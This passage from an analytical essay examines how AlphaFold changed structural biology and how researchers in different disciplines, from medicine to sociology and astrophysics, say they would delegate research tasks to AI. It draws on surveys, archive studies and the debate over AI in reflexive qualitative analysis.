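He was still unprepared for the 2020 results, having expected programs to get the details of most proteins right only in the late 2020s. He wrote that the core field, including his own favourite problem, had been "blown to pieces", and that his colleagues could work on minor remaining problems, find other solutions to the same problems or leave. A speaker at the conference compared the feeling to seeing one's child leave home. A doctoral student in structure prediction wrote on the research blog Blopig that he thought nobody had expected a solution so soon.

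Yet prediction researchers accepted AlphaFold 2's advance as real more readily than anyone else. On Twitter, AlQuraishi saw more mixed reactions among people who worked further from the problem. The blind test probably explains much of this difference. Prediction researchers had spent three weeks on the same proteins and could compare their scores with AlphaFold 2's, whereas people outside the field wondered whether the program had just memorised known structures.

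Experimentalists were more guarded. A few days after the result, Betts (2020), a self-described old protein crystallographer, asked a mailing list whether it was really transformational and whether it worked for membrane proteins. Some people on Twitter said they would be interested once the error was down to 0.2 ångströms. AlQuraishi thought this missed the point, since an error of 3 or 4 ångströms is good enough for a great deal of biology. By 2023 the worry was partly about money. Read, Baker and colleagues (2023) wrote in *AlphaFold and the future of structural biology* that it would be foolish not to make full use of AlphaFold, but they had also heard that some reviewers of grants and papers now thought it had made experiments redundant. Terwilliger announced his paper to fellow structural biologists as an article that would help them make the case for experiment. He and his co-authors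 had an obvious interest in that conclusion, though anyone can check the errors they measured.

Both kinds of unease were still present in 2026. In *What is the post-AlphaFold era*, a writer on the Biophysical Society's blog described some colleagues who distrust AlphaFold because of the hype, and others who wonder whether they are still important after seeing it perfectly predict a structure they spent years on.

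Biologists who use protein structures but don't determine them had the least reason to worry. AlQuraishi ran a Twitter poll on how excited biologists were, and around 80% of respondents chose pretty or very excited and about 10% chose "meh". He called the poll very unscientific, and his followers were surely more interested in prediction than most biologists are.

### What experimentalists did next

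Experimentalists kept depositing protein structures at the same rate, or slightly faster, after AlphaFold 2 was released in July 2021. Hill and Stein tested whether it was replacing experiments by counting structures in the Protein Data Bank, the public archive where experimentalists have to deposit a structure before they can publish a paper on it. After removing duplicates, non-protein structures and those from the Covid-19 virus, they had 61,638 structures from 2017 to early 2024. More than 60% of the structures near the end of the period came from data collected after AlphaFold 2's release, so experimentalists were not just finishing old projects. *Cell*, *Nature* and *Science* also published experimental structures about as often as before.

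Hill and Stein suggest that experiments may still reveal things that predictions miss, or that scientists with secure jobs may prefer to keep doing what they are good at. The steady interest of the best journals counts somewhat against the second explanation, but referees in structural biology are often structural biologists too and may share that preference. AlQuraishi had predicted that programs like AlphaFold would take more than three to five years to begin undercutting crystallography. These data end just over three years after his essay, so they can't show whether he was wrong.

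Experimentalists did change how they worked. X-ray data lack some of the information needed to calculate a structure, and researchers usually get round this with molecular replacement, in which they use the known shape of a similar protein as a starting point. This used to require that somebody had already solved a similar protein. Among proteins that resembled nothing in the archive, just under half of crystallographers' structures relied on molecular replacement before AlphaFold, and the share rose by 21 percentage points afterwards. By early 2024, more than half of the molecular-replacement structures without a close relative in the archive started from an AlphaFold prediction, compared with 10% of those with one. (These shares cover only the structures for which researchers named their starting point.)

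Crystallographers who delegate structure prediction to AI still have to check that the final structure agrees with the X-ray data. Some evidence suggests that quality has held up. In *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers*, Sun, Choi and Yin (2026) found that structures from papers citing AlphaFold 2 fitted their data less well on average, but found no such difference among structures with equally sharp data. Scientists seem to have used AlphaFold more on difficult proteins. Papers citing AlphaFold 2 accounted for 20.5% of the structures deposited in 2024.

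Innovation Growth Lab (2025), a research group, analysed 5 million papers, patents and structures. *Impact of AI on Scientific Knowledge Production*, which summarises the results, reports that scientists who used AlphaFold 2 deposited 45 to 49% more structures than similar scientists who did not. Some of this gap probably existed before they adopted it. Hill and Stein cite Yu (2026), who found that highly productive structural biologists were more likely to take up AlphaFold.

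### New proteins or familiar ones

It is less clear whether AlphaFold has changed which proteins experimentalists choose to study. Hill and Stein found almost no sign that experimentalists had moved towards proteins that AlphaFold predicts badly. Three other teams found a shift but disagree about its direction.

Mohnen and Gans (2026), in *How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge*, calculated how much of the chain AlphaFold 2 predicts with high confidence for each of 530,495 proteins. They compared how deposits of experimental structures changed after 2021 for well-predicted and badly predicted proteins. For proteins predicted with high confidence along the whole chain, deposits rose by 41%, and new structures of proteins already in the archive rose by 64%. The number of first structures of unsolved proteins did not rise, and the newly solved proteins were more often close relatives of ones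 already solved. Experimentalists deposited more structures of proteins in new positions or attached to other molecules, and fewer with entirely new folds. Mohnen and Gans worry about this shift because later prediction programs will learn from the structures that experimentalists deposit today.

Sun and colleagues analyzed 245,396 entries in the same archive and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. The share of structures from novel groups of proteins had been falling by 1.2 percentage points a year, but stopped falling after AlphaFold 2 came out. By late 2024 it was 4.4 points above the old trend. The change was concentrated in proteins that AlphaFold predicts with high confidence, which makes the conflict hard to dismiss. Qian (2026), whose results Hill and Stein report, found that within narrow classes of proteins, experimentalists moved away from the best-predicted proteins, especially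 those that few other scientists needed.

Both answers are still uncertain, but Mohnen and Gans seem to have the better design for isolating AlphaFold's effect. They compare research on well-predicted and badly predicted proteins, which went through the same pandemic and the same improvements in microscopes, whereas a change in the field's overall trend around 2021 could have several causes. Citations to AlphaFold do not fully solve this problem for Sun and colleagues, because a scientist who has already chosen an unusual protein has more reason to use a prediction. But well-predicted proteins differ from badly predicted ones in many ways, and Mohnen and Gans can adjust only for those they measured.

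### Other biologists, drug developers and jobs

The clearest effect was on biologists who don't determine structures. Hill and Stein studied 546,646 proteins from a curated database, of which only about 8% had an experimental structure before AlphaFold. For the rest, the predictions provided new structural information. After 2021, publications on these unsolved proteins rose by 16 to 25% relative to solved ones, and by 35 to 40% by 2024, excluding papers that report structures. The two groups had followed similar trends before. Sun and colleagues agree on this point, having found a similar shift among papers that make use of structures.

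The biochemist Andrea Pauli's laboratory had found a protein called Bouncer on the surface of zebrafish eggs and shown that fertilisation requires it, but did not know how Bouncer recognises sperm. AlphaFold's predicted shape for Tmem81, a protein whose role in reproduction was unknown, led the team to suspect that Tmem81 joins with two other sperm proteins to recognise Bouncer. Further experiments confirmed this. Hill told Kellogg Insight, in *What Happens When AI Transforms a Specialized Field Overnight?* (2026), that without a prediction the team would have had to wait and hope that someone else made a breakthrough.

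Early drug research has not shifted in the same way. Hill and Stein counted published tests of whether drug-like molecules bind to particular proteins and found no significant move towards proteins whose structures were previously unsolved. Their estimates are imprecise, and companies leave much of this work unpublished. Still, a company needs to know that a protein matters in a disease before it looks for a drug to block it, and a predicted shape alone can't establish that. In *AI and science are colliding*, Innovation Growth Lab likewise describes the effects on patents and clinical research as moderate and mixed.

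Evidence about jobs and funding is thin. Hill and Stein cite two studies of careers and laboratories. Cavalli (2024) found that after the first AlphaFold, prediction laboratories run by life scientists hired more computer scientists. Yu found that AlphaFold 2 widened the gap in citations between structural biologists who were already highly cited and the rest. Neither result shows whether crystallographers lost posts or grants. Read and colleagues heard stories about sceptical grant reviewers, but these remain anecdotes.

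### What biologists handed over and what they kept

Biologists handed the first estimate of a protein's shape over to AI. Crystallographers start from that estimate, and people like Pauli, who might never have got an experimental structure, use it to decide what to test.

Biologists kept doing experiments, partly because a protein moves among many structures. Lane, a scientist at a German X-ray laser centre, argues that the main limit of AlphaFold 2 and similar programs is that they predict only one. Experimentalists can choose the conditions that matter, for example by determining a protein's structure with a drug attached or at a particular acidity. Biologists also still work out what a protein does in the cell, as Pauli's team did with its follow-up experiments. They choose which proteins to study, usually because of a question about a disease or a process in the cell, although the predictions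 now affect which questions look feasible.

A few researchers refuse to hand over even the first estimate. John Trant, who works on computer-aided drug design, does not use AlphaFold because he can't trace how it produced a structure or check the assumptions behind it. He thinks good science requires a "chain of custody of why" from the data to the conclusion. Mathematicians have a similar complaint about proofs that nobody understands, but Trant's concern is mostly practical, because he wants to be able to find the mistake when something goes wrong. His remarks appear in the AAUP-NC Genuine Intelligence Project's *What Was AlphaFold?*, a newsletter from a professors' association that is strongly critical of the AI industry.

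Surveys and interview studies of structural biologists are scarce. The newsletter quotes one survey, from a later version of Hill and Stein's paper, without giving the number of respondents. Asked whether they trusted predictions enough to skip experimental validation, 29% of the structural biologists said never, 42% said usually not, and 6% said always or most of the time. They also reported spending 40% of their time on determining structures, down from 47% before AlphaFold. The newsletter presents the 6% as the share who trust AlphaFold's results, but the question was about skipping validation, and a crystallographer who starts every project from an AlphaFold prediction could truthfully answer "never".

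## What researchers in different disciplines say they would delegate, 2023 to 2026

Since late 2023, several research teams and publishers have surveyed researchers in many disciplines about AI. The results largely agree that researchers are most willing to let AI find and summarise other people's work, and warier of letting it design studies or analyse data. The results agree less on how disciplines differ. Computer scientists and medical researchers are usually more receptive than others in these surveys, but the gaps are small, and seniority often matters as much as field.

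### Which tasks researchers would hand over

Liao, Antoniak and colleagues (*LLMs as Research Tools*, 2024) emailed 107,346 published authors between November 2023 and April 2024 and analysed answers from 816 of them. (This is not the Liao who studied ChatGPT messages.) About 81% had used a language model in their research. At least occasionally, 49% used one to look things up and 45% to edit their writing, but 69% had never used one to clean or analyse data.

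This could simply mean that the models of the time were bad at analysing data. However, the researchers also had to rate how acceptable each use would be in a future where models never made things up and always credited their sources. On a scale from 1 to 5, they still gave only 2.9 to developing ideas and about 3.0 to data analysis, compared with at least 3.4 for looking things up, editing and writing. So some of the reluctance seems to have been about who ought to do the work, which more reliable models would not change. (Oddly, respondents also gave at least 3.4 to generating data, so some of them may have understood the categories differently from the people who wrote them.)

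The 2025 *Nature* survey of PhD students, who came from 107 countries, shows a similar order. Angelini and Lyrvall report how many students chose each answer, from which one can work out these shares:

| Task | Comfortable using AI | Uncomfortable |
|---|---|---|
| Summarising literature | 52% | 31% |
| Tracking new literature | 43% | 35% |
| Writing a research article | 31% | 50% |
| Designing experiments | 30% | 45% |
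| Collecting and analysing data | 29% | 50% |

The remaining students were neutral or didn't know.

These averages could arise in two quite different ways. Most students might draw the same line between reading and the rest of research, or some might accept AI for everything while others accept it for nothing. To find out, Angelini and Lyrvall used latent class analysis. This method assumes that a sample is a mixture of a few hidden groups, each with its own typical pattern of answers. It estimates the size and typical answers of each group, and researchers choose the number of groups that best balances fit, simplicity and how clearly the groups differ. Four groups did best:

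| Group | Share of students | Comfortable summarising | Comfortable writing | Comfortable analysing data | Comfortable designing experiments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Division of labour | 44% | 60% | 33% | 33% | 36% |
| Status quo | 34% | 25% | 8% | 8% | 7% |
| All-purpose | 16% | 94% | 77% | 74% | 76% |
| Undecided | 7% | 29% | 21% | 10% | 10% |

Both explanations are partly right. The largest group accepts AI for literature work but is much less keen on it for other tasks, while half of the students belong to groups that broadly support or oppose it. Most of the undecided students answered "don't know" to every question.

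Students in the "division of labour" group drew a less firm boundary than the name suggests. Slightly more of them were comfortable with using AI to design experiments (36%) than were uncomfortable (33%), and most of the others were neutral. They leaned against using it to write articles, but only 14% were very uncomfortable with that. Firm opposition came from the status quo group, where more than 70% were very uncomfortable with using AI for each of writing, analysis and design. Many of the division-of-labour students would probably accept AI-designed experiments if a supervisor or a journal told them this was fine.

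Publishers' figures on AI use follow a similar order. In a 2025 survey by the publisher Elsevier, 61% of researchers used AI to find and summarise new studies and 51% used it for literature reviews, but only 38% used it to analyse data and 38% to draft papers or reports (Evans, 2026, *How AI is transforming researchers’ daily work*).

The June 2024 survey of researchers at Germany's Max Planck and Fraunhofer societies is a partial exception. Their most common uses of AI included testing ideas, writing code and drafting papers, according to 190researchblog. They also used AI more for the tasks that took up most of their time, which suggests that researchers delegate time-consuming work even when it is central to their research. Some of these uses may have involved specialised programs rather than chatbots.

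About 26% of the German researchers used AI at least daily, and 22% never used it for work. They most often blamed limited use on legal uncertainty, lack of knowledge and a lack of suitable tools, each named by about 17%. Employers could help with these practical obstacles. Lack of skill may be a bigger obstacle than people realise. When Chugunova and her colleagues showed the researchers a picture of a visual phenomenon and asked them to write a prompt that would get a language model to identify it, only 21% succeeded.

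Chugunova also found that attitudes varied with the kind of work people did. In the Horizons interview *It's difficult for AI to achieve a high degree of precision*, she divides the researchers into line managers, analysts and "doers", who carry out manual and technical tasks. The doers were the most sceptical, which didn't surprise her, because AI has little to offer them. A field whose members work mostly at a laboratory bench may therefore look more reluctant than one whose members work mostly at a computer, even if both have the same opinion of AI.

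### Differences between disciplines

Liao, Antoniak and colleagues surveyed researchers in early 2024 and found no significant difference between fields in how often they used language models, but attitudes did differ. On a five-point scale, computer scientists rated using a model for editing 0.57 points more acceptable than social scientists and humanities scholars did, and rated generating data 0.53 points more acceptable than natural scientists and engineers did. Computer scientists were also more comfortable telling colleagues that they used AI, averaging 4.1, compared with 3.5 in the social sciences and humanities and 3.4 in biology and medicine. One respondent attributed people's silence about their use to "academic shame".

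The analysis included fewer than 1% of the authors who were emailed, and only around 95 of those included worked in biology or medicine, so the survey could easily have missed modest differences in use between fields. The computer scientists were also less senior than the other respondents, and senior researchers generally found AI editing less acceptable. Because Liao, Antoniak and colleagues tested field and seniority separately, career stage may explain part of the gap over editing. It is less likely to explain the gap over disclosure, where seniority made no significant difference.

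The PhD survey allows only one comparison between fields. About three quarters of the students worked in science, technology, engineering or mathematics (STEM), and the others in medicine and health. Angelini and Lyrvall found that STEM students had about 36% higher odds of being in the status quo group rather than the division-of-labour group. If medicine had 60 status quo students for every 100 in the division-of-labour group, STEM would have about 82. The comparison is between students of similar age, career stage and frequency of AI use, so the difference does not arise just because medical students use AI more. The two fields did not differ significantly in their ratios of all-purpose or undecided students to division-of-labour students.

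This analysis groups mathematicians with chemists and electrical engineers as "STEM", so it cannot show whether a strong objection in one of these fields produced the whole difference.

Publishers have divided their results into more disciplines, though they tend to report them in less detail. Wiley surveyed researchers in 2024, and a follow-up on how they used AI drew 4,946 responses, according to *Wiley Study Identifies Emerging AI Research Applications* (2025). In Wiley's results, 44% of computer scientists and 38% of medical researchers wanted to be early adopters of AI, compared with 34% of all researchers. Life scientists were the least likely to want this, at 27%, but they had used AI to conduct or write up research about as often as people in other fields. If medicine and the life sciences really differ this much, combining them in a survey, as Liao, Antoniak and colleagues did, will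 hide the difference.

A 2025 survey of 1,017 researchers by Springer Nature and TBI Communications is one of the few to report mathematicians' answers separately. Trivedi, Matricardi and Kaindl (2026), in *Researchers embrace AI. The disclosure gap is the challenge*, write that a small minority of respondents expected not to use AI at all in future, and that mathematicians were more likely than others to say so. Researchers in the humanities and social sciences were more enthusiastic about AI-assisted publishing than those in many STEM fields. The article gives no percentages for either comparison, and Springer Nature had an interest in finding enthusiasm because it was launching a journal for AI-assisted research. The mathematicians also answered before the AI proofs of 2026, which may have made them more or less willing to use AI.

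### Whether scientists would pursue an AI's idea

People may answer differently when they have a particular idea in front of them. Bao and colleagues invited 112,101 scientists to judge AI hypotheses about their own papers, and 6,749 took part. After removing incomplete and careless answers, they had 25,139 sets of ratings from 5,259 people. About two thirds of the papers were in biology and a fifth in medicine, with 9% in social science and 3% in chemistry. (Feelings ran high. Some scientists who disliked AI sent inappropriate replies to early versions of the invitation, while others sent praise and offered to collaborate.)

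Participants first had to pass a short test, which included choosing the more novel of two hypotheses. They then rated each hypothesis from 1 to 9 for novelty, feasibility and probability, and from 1 to 7 for their willingness to pursue it.

Scientists preferred hypotheses they thought were probable. Each extra point they gave a hypothesis for probability went with a 0.31-point increase in their willingness to pursue it, compared with only about 0.12 or 0.13 for an extra point of novelty or feasibility. They were also more willing to pursue hypotheses that resembled their own, although they rated these as less novel. The preference for probable hypotheses was stronger in biology and medicine than in social science. Bao and colleagues suggest that failed experiments cost biomedical researchers more, which makes risky ideas less attractive.

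Among hypotheses with the same ratings, medical researchers were the most willing to pursue the AI's idea and social scientists the least, with biologists and chemists in between. Bao and colleagues describe the gap between medical researchers and social scientists as 8%, or about a quarter of a point on the seven-point scale. This is small compared with the variation in individual answers, which had a standard deviation of 1.92 points, so a scientist's field is a poor predictor of whether she would pursue a particular suggestion.

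Social scientists also rated the hypotheses lower for novelty, feasibility and probability than scientists in any other field did, and the quarter-point gap is in addition to these lower ratings. Bao and colleagues think that language models may struggle in fields with many competing theories, where there is no standard view for a model to reproduce. They offer this only as an interpretation, but they did test an alternative explanation, that the models had seen too little social science in training. In a sample of training text, social science vocabulary was better represented than that of biology or chemistry.

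### Senior social scientists

Bao and colleagues report that the differences between fields vanished when they allowed the effect of seniority to vary by field. They measured seniority mainly by how often other scientists cite a person compared with others in the same field. In a model of this kind, the figure for each field describes only people at the very bottom of that ranking, so the differences that vanished were those between junior scientists in different fields. The result does not mean that discipline is irrelevant once you account for seniority.

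They also divided the scientists into thirds by citations. In the least-cited third, no two fields differed significantly, and the largest gap was 0.08 points. In the most-cited third, social scientists were 0.25 points less willing than biologists, 0.29 less than chemists and 0.37 less than medical researchers.

The gap between disciplines is mostly between highly cited social scientists and highly cited scientists in other fields. In social science, the most cited researchers were about half a point less willing than the least cited, while in the other three fields the difference was about a tenth of a point or less. Bao and colleagues write that senior scientists in every field are less willing. Their estimates agree, but outside social science the drop is too small to be important. One of their tests of the overall pattern also narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance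 (p = 0.053), so a replication would be useful.

The gap between junior and senior social scientists should close if today's junior researchers keep their present views as they become senior. It will persist if highly cited researchers are choosier because they already have plenty of ideas. A single survey can't show which of these is true. It also can't show that the reluctance is about AI, because all the respondents knew the hypotheses came from a language model. A famous sociologist might be just as unenthusiastic about five suggestions from a colleague.

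The models were also fairly old, such as GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, which are much weaker than the best models of late 2026. Better ideas might raise willingness everywhere, but they would not necessarily persuade the senior researchers, whose reluctance did not come from low ratings.

### AI as a judge of ideas

Scientists could also have AI judge which ideas are good. Bao and colleagues gave three AI models (Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek R1 and a version of OpenAI's o4-mini that searches the web) the same instructions and rating scales as the scientists. None of the models' ratings had a correlation above 0.35 with the scientists' ratings, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 would be none.

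The main problem was that the AI judges rated nearly every idea as fairly good, so a laboratory that used them to filter its ideas would reject very few. Scientists gave very low scores to weak ideas, while the models' scores clustered just above the middle of the scale. Encouraging the models to use extreme scores increased the standard deviation of their ratings by only 0.33 points on the nine-point scale.

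The AI judges also seemed to favour AI hypotheses. For novelty, DeepSeek R1 gave the AI hypotheses an average of 7.3 and the scientists' own hypotheses 6.2, while Gemini gave them 6.7 and 4.4. The scientists did not rate human hypotheses in the same way, so there are no human ratings to compare with these. The AI hypotheses may have been more novel, but the scores are weak evidence of this because the judges share much of their training with the models they were judging.

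Asking the models to choose between two hypotheses worked a little better. They picked the one the scientist preferred 53 to 61% of the time, where chance would give 50%. However, their choices shifted when Bao and colleagues reworded the question without changing its meaning.

People are not very consistent judges either. Bao and colleagues found that independent reviewers of 26,731 conference submissions agreed on which of two papers was better only 61% of the time. They then trained a fairly small language model on scientists' own ratings, and it predicted preferences correctly 62 to 69% of the time in biology and 62 to 67% in social science. They say this exceeds agreement between reviewers, but the comparison is loose because the reviewers were judging whole papers. The result still suggests that much of what looks like a field's taste can be learned from examples. In biology and social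 science, which had plenty of ratings, a model trained on one field alone did slightly better than a model trained on all four fields.

The models had a related weakness when generating ideas. They almost never proposed that an expected effect would be absent, for example that a drug thought to lower blood pressure does not lower it. Scientists proposed an absent effect in only 0.8% of papers, but for about 91% of those papers, none of the 26 models did.

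### What researchers say and what they do

Many people seem to use AI even for tasks they say they are uncomfortable delegating. Half of the PhD students were uncomfortable using AI to collect and analyse data, yet data analysis took up about a third of the research sessions that Anthropic studied. However, a minority of enthusiasts could account for many of those sessions, and the PhD students answered before coding agents became popular. Liao, Shan and Chatterji found that reading and writing made up more than half of the average scientist's ChatGPT messages. That fits the students' comfort with AI for literature work better than their discomfort with AI writing. But writing with AI can mean editing a paragraph as well as drafting an article, and people have been happy to use it for editing since the earliest surveys.

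Published papers allow a comparison of behaviour by field without a survey. Bao and colleagues classified 39 million papers in medicine and social science from 2010 to 2025 by whether their titles and abstracts showed AI as a method or a topic. Papers involving AI were more common in medicine, and had been since before language models. This matches medical researchers' greater willingness to pursue AI ideas, but familiarity with AI may not explain that willingness. Scientists who had published more work involving AI were no more willing than others, once the analysis accounted for their ratings, field and seniority.

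Counting papers in this way also misses a sociologist who has ChatGPT draft her introduction, unless AI is also part of her method or subject. The count is therefore a better measure of which fields do research with AI, or on it, than of which fields let AI write.

Authors' disclosures are no better for comparing fields, because some fields disclose much more than others. In the Springer Nature survey, 70% of medical researchers said they always disclosed their use of AI when submitting or publishing, and only 9% said they never did. Trivedi and colleagues report that just 34% of STEM researchers always disclosed it. Counting disclosures would therefore overestimate how much medicine uses AI compared with STEM.

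This result seems to conflict with the earlier finding that people in biology and medicine were less comfortable about disclosure than computer scientists. Both could be right if biologists pulled down the average for the combined group, or if medical researchers disclose because they feel they have to. Norms may also have shifted between early 2024 and 2025, and they are still far from settled. In the Oxford University Press survey of around 2,600 researchers (Research Agenda, *AI and the research system*, 2026), 74% were unclear on when they should disclose AI use (Heaton, *Supporting researchers to disclose AI use with confidence*, 2026).

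### Which differences recur

The contrast between medicine and other fields has the most support, because it appears in three separate samples that were asked different questions. Medical PhD students were less often uncomfortable across the board than STEM students, medical researchers were the most willing to pursue AI-generated hypotheses, and an above-average share of medical researchers wanted to be early adopters. However, each difference was modest, and each comparison was with a different set of fields.

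Computer scientists were more accepting of AI than other researchers in both surveys that reported their answers separately. The surveys were from 2023 and 2024, so they don't show how computer scientists feel now that AI can do much of their programming.

The evidence on social scientists is mixed. They were the least willing to pursue AI-generated hypotheses, and they and humanities scholars found AI editing less acceptable than computer scientists did. But the Springer Nature survey found social scientists keener on AI-assisted publishing than many STEM researchers. These findings do not necessarily conflict, since a scholar may want AI's help publishing a paper but not its hypotheses.

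Nearly every survey found differences by age or career stage. Younger researchers in Germany used AI more. Among the 816 authors, those with more than ten years of experience were more troubled by AI editing and data analysis than those with four to ten. In the Springer Nature survey, PhD students and early-career academics were the most interested in a journal that integrates AI. Only the PhD survey found no effect of career stage, and it compared people in their first two years with people a few years further on. Women and non-binary respondents to the 2023 to 2024 survey rated AI use 0.35 points less acceptable than men did, a gap not much smaller than those between fields. Differences between disciplines may therefore partly reflect the age and gender of the people who work in them.

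### Missing comparisons

None of these surveys puts the same questions about particular tasks to mathematicians, biologists and historians. The three that asked about willingness in most detail covered these fields:

| Survey | What people judged | Fields one can compare |
|---|---|---|
| Liao, Antoniak and colleagues | Six uses of language models | Computer science; natural science and engineering; biology and medicine; social science and humanities |
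| Angelini and Lyrvall | Comfort with AI for five tasks | STEM; medicine and health |
| Bao and colleagues | AI hypotheses about their own papers | Biology; chemistry; medicine; social science |

Mathematicians, physicists, astronomers and alignment researchers never appear here as separate groups. Humanities scholars appear only together with social scientists, who often work with statistics and have quite different uses for AI. The ChatGPT records distinguish mathematics and physics from five other scientific fields, but leave out the social sciences and humanities. Bibliographic databases have broader coverage. *When AI Meets Science* (Castro-Torres, Giner-Miguelez and Crosas, 2026) analysed more than 227 million scholarly works from 1960 to 2024 across four broad domains. But these databases show only where AI appears in research, not which tasks researchers would refuse to give it.

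Surveys of single disciplines fill some of these gaps, but differences in timing can easily obscure differences between fields. About a quarter of the German researchers used AI daily in June 2024, compared with nearly half of the scientists in the survey that Codreanu and colleagues published in September 2026. A better comparison may come from Britain, where RAND Europe will run the first full national survey of how researchers use AI, according to its *AI in research*.

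## Social scientists, humanities scholars and astrophysicists, 2023 to 2026

Many sociologists, economists and astrophysicists let AI correct their prose or write their code, but far fewer seem willing to let it interpret their results. In some of these fields, interpretation is most of the work. Some astrophysicists also think that research exists partly to train people, so a machine that wrote excellent papers could still defeat that purpose. The evidence for this contrast is uneven, because surveys have measured how much people use AI for code and text, while the objections to AI interpretation come mostly from essays and open letters, whose writers presumably feel more strongly than their colleagues.

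### Surveys of social scientists

*Generative AI in Sociological Research* (Alvero, Stoltz and colleagues, 2025) surveyed people who had recently published in any of 50 sociology journals. It received 433 responses between January and June 2025. About half came from people who had published computational papers, which use methods such as machine learning or automated text analysis. The team deliberately invited more of this group and weighted the answers to correct for it.

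Writing was the most common use. About 34% had used AI for tasks like fixing grammar or paraphrasing their own text. Only 22% of computational scholars and 14% of the others used it for analysis, and the computational scholars mostly wanted help writing and debugging code. Just 4.5% of respondents agreed that AI output can be trusted. One described AI as "an inexperienced, mediocre RA" (research assistant) and gave it only simple work that was easy to check. Respondents were judging the models of early 2025, which were much weaker than today's, and 40% expected improvement within two or three years.

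The computational scholars hardly differed from the rest in their attitudes to AI or how often they used it. About 28% of them used it weekly, compared with 25% of the others. These results don't show whether qualitative sociologists, who work with interviews and observation, feel the same as quantitative ones. The non-computational group also included people who run ordinary statistical analyses, and Alvero and colleagues did not report the qualitative researchers separately.

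Anthropic's early 2026 survey of social scientists covered only quantitative researchers. Of these, 81% had tried generative AI for research and 20% regularly used coding agents. Agent use ranged from 39% in economics to 4% in education, with political science at 25% and public health at 6%. The most common use of AI was generating code, which 97% of agent users and 77% of other AI users reported. Editing prose was second. Only a third of AI users had ever had AI draft prose, and the practice was common only among economists and management researchers.

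Anthropic has a commercial interest in these results because it sells Claude Code, which 86% of the agent users used. Self-selection probably makes the totals too high, but it doesn't easily explain why editing was so much more popular than drafting, since Claude can do both. Most respondents thought AI would help them write publishable papers, but 70% were less optimistic about its effect on social science as a whole.

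The Association for Public Policy Analysis and Management, an American research association, surveyed 322 of its members in April and May 2026. According to PolicyViz's *Many Researchers Use AI. Most Want Their Professional Associations to Help* (2026), 84% had used a general AI assistant for research or policy analysis in the past year, but only 29% had used AI coding tools, though some of the others may have asked a chatbot for code. Four in five said concerns about accuracy, reliability or usefulness kept them from using AI more. Most (91%) wanted clearer standards for disclosing AI use, so policy researchers have adopted these tools well before agreeing on rules for using them.

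None of the three surveys included a question about letting AI interpret respondents' findings. The closest evidence is that social scientists were less willing than biologists, chemists or medical researchers to pursue hypotheses written by AI, which suggests that their interest in using AI to write code does not extend to using it to generate ideas.

### The case against AI in reflexive analysis

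Qualitative researchers have issued the firmest refusal. In 2025 Jowsey, Braun, Clarke, Lupton and Fine published an open letter rejecting generative AI for reflexive qualitative research, and 419 researchers from more than 30 countries signed it.

Suppose a sociologist interviews 20 nurses who have left their jobs. She labels passages in the transcripts, for example "guilt about colleagues", which researchers call coding, and then groups the labels into broader themes. In some kinds of qualitative research, a second person codes the same transcripts and the two calculate how often they agree, to keep personal bias in check. Researchers who do reflexive analysis have no use for this measure because they embrace being subjective, as Glessmer (2026) explains on her blog. If the sociologist used to be a nurse, she may hear resentment where an outsider hears tiredness, and she is expected to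 examine why and to use her interpretation openly.

From the passages that De Paoli, one of the letter's critics, quotes, its main argument goes like this:

1. Generative AI works by statistical prediction and has no understanding of the world or of what language means.
2. Reflexive analysis consists of making meaning from what people say, while reflecting on one's own part in doing so.
3. Something without understanding cannot make meaning, so only a human can do reflexive analysis.
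4. Coding is already part of the analysis, so researchers should not use generative AI at any stage, even for the first labels.

Jowsey et al. (2025) also object that AI harms the environment and the workers who filter toxic content out of it, according to Glessmer's (2026) summary in *Currently reading Jowsey et al. (2025)*. They admit that this point is more ethical than methodological. It would apply equally to a chemist who uses AI to tidy up an abstract.

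The first premise is the most disputed, but the letter's argument may not depend on it. Even if a model understood every interview perfectly, a sociologist who let it do the coding would not do the reflecting that the method requires. She would also know her data less well, and might not notice that they were too thin to support a conclusion. This is a good argument against delegating the analysis, but a much weaker one against using a model to assist with it. If she coded all 20 interviews herself and then asked a model to look for passages that contradict her themes, she would not seem to lose anything.

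### Replies from other qualitative researchers

Several replies accept part of the letter but object to the total ban. Greenhalgh, in *Reflexive Qualitative Research and Generative AI*, shares the concerns about meaning, reflexivity, bias and the environment, but thinks they don't justify rejecting every use. She distinguishes AI-led from human-led analysis. Friese, Nguyen-Trung and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Positions*, write as qualitative researchers and worry that a blanket refusal would isolate their field and stop its methods from developing. Ibrahim, Nelson and Voyer, in *Should Generative AI be Used in Reflexive Qualitative Research?*, point out that generative AI covers more than one method. It includes many models that scholars can run and configure themselves, and some handle context well, which qualitative researchers value.

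De Paoli (2025), in *Can machines perform a qualitative data analysis?*, rejects more of the argument. He thinks researchers should test whether a person working with a model can produce an analysis close enough to a human one, and that it is a mistake to ask whether the machine really understands. Jowsey and other colleagues had already tested Microsoft's Copilot on five sets of interviews that other researchers had analysed. For one set, Copilot invented seven of its eight quotations and altered the other. De Paoli objected that they had given it all the interviews at once and asked for every step of the analysis in a single prompt. He broke the work on the same interviews into steps and got 273 labelled quotations. He searched the transcripts for 21 of these and found them all, although the model had left words out of four.

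This makes it likely that the invented quotations were largely due to how Jowsey and her colleagues ran their test, though a sample of 21 is too small to rule out that the model invented as many as one quotation in eight. But De Paoli doesn't really answer the argument about reflexivity. His test compares the finished analyses, whereas a reflexive researcher cares about what she did and learned while producing hers. He also says he doesn't expect the system to have done better than the original researchers.

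Goh (2026), in *Qualitative researchers’ AI rejection is based on identity, not reason*, criticizes the letter for allowing no exceptions, even with safeguards. He founded an AI platform for qualitative research, so he has a commercial interest in the debate. On the other side, Couto Teixeira, Tschopp and Jobin (2025), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Qualitative Research Methods*, argue that generative AI is not a valid method for qualitative coding.

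British market researchers, who also do a lot of interviewing, have taken a position between the two. According to Research Live's *UK qualitative researchers write to MRS over AI ‘threat’*, they told their professional body, the Market Research Society, that AI "can help at various points" but that nobody should call a study led by AI "qualitative". This is close to Greenhalgh's distinction, and it seems easier to defend than rejecting any use of AI tools.

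### David Hogg's question

In September 2025 a guest speaker in New York University's physics department had an AI system called Denario write whole astrophysics papers, some silly and some plausible, on the screen behind him as he talked. He told an audience of mostly graduate students that the field no longer needed graduate students. One of the students, Matthew Daunt, told the astrophysicist David Hogg straight afterwards, "I'm not cattle". According to *The Last Astronomers* (Sokol, 2026), the incident led Hogg to write an essay on what would be lost. About 100 of the world's few thousand astrophysicists emailed him within a few days of its release.

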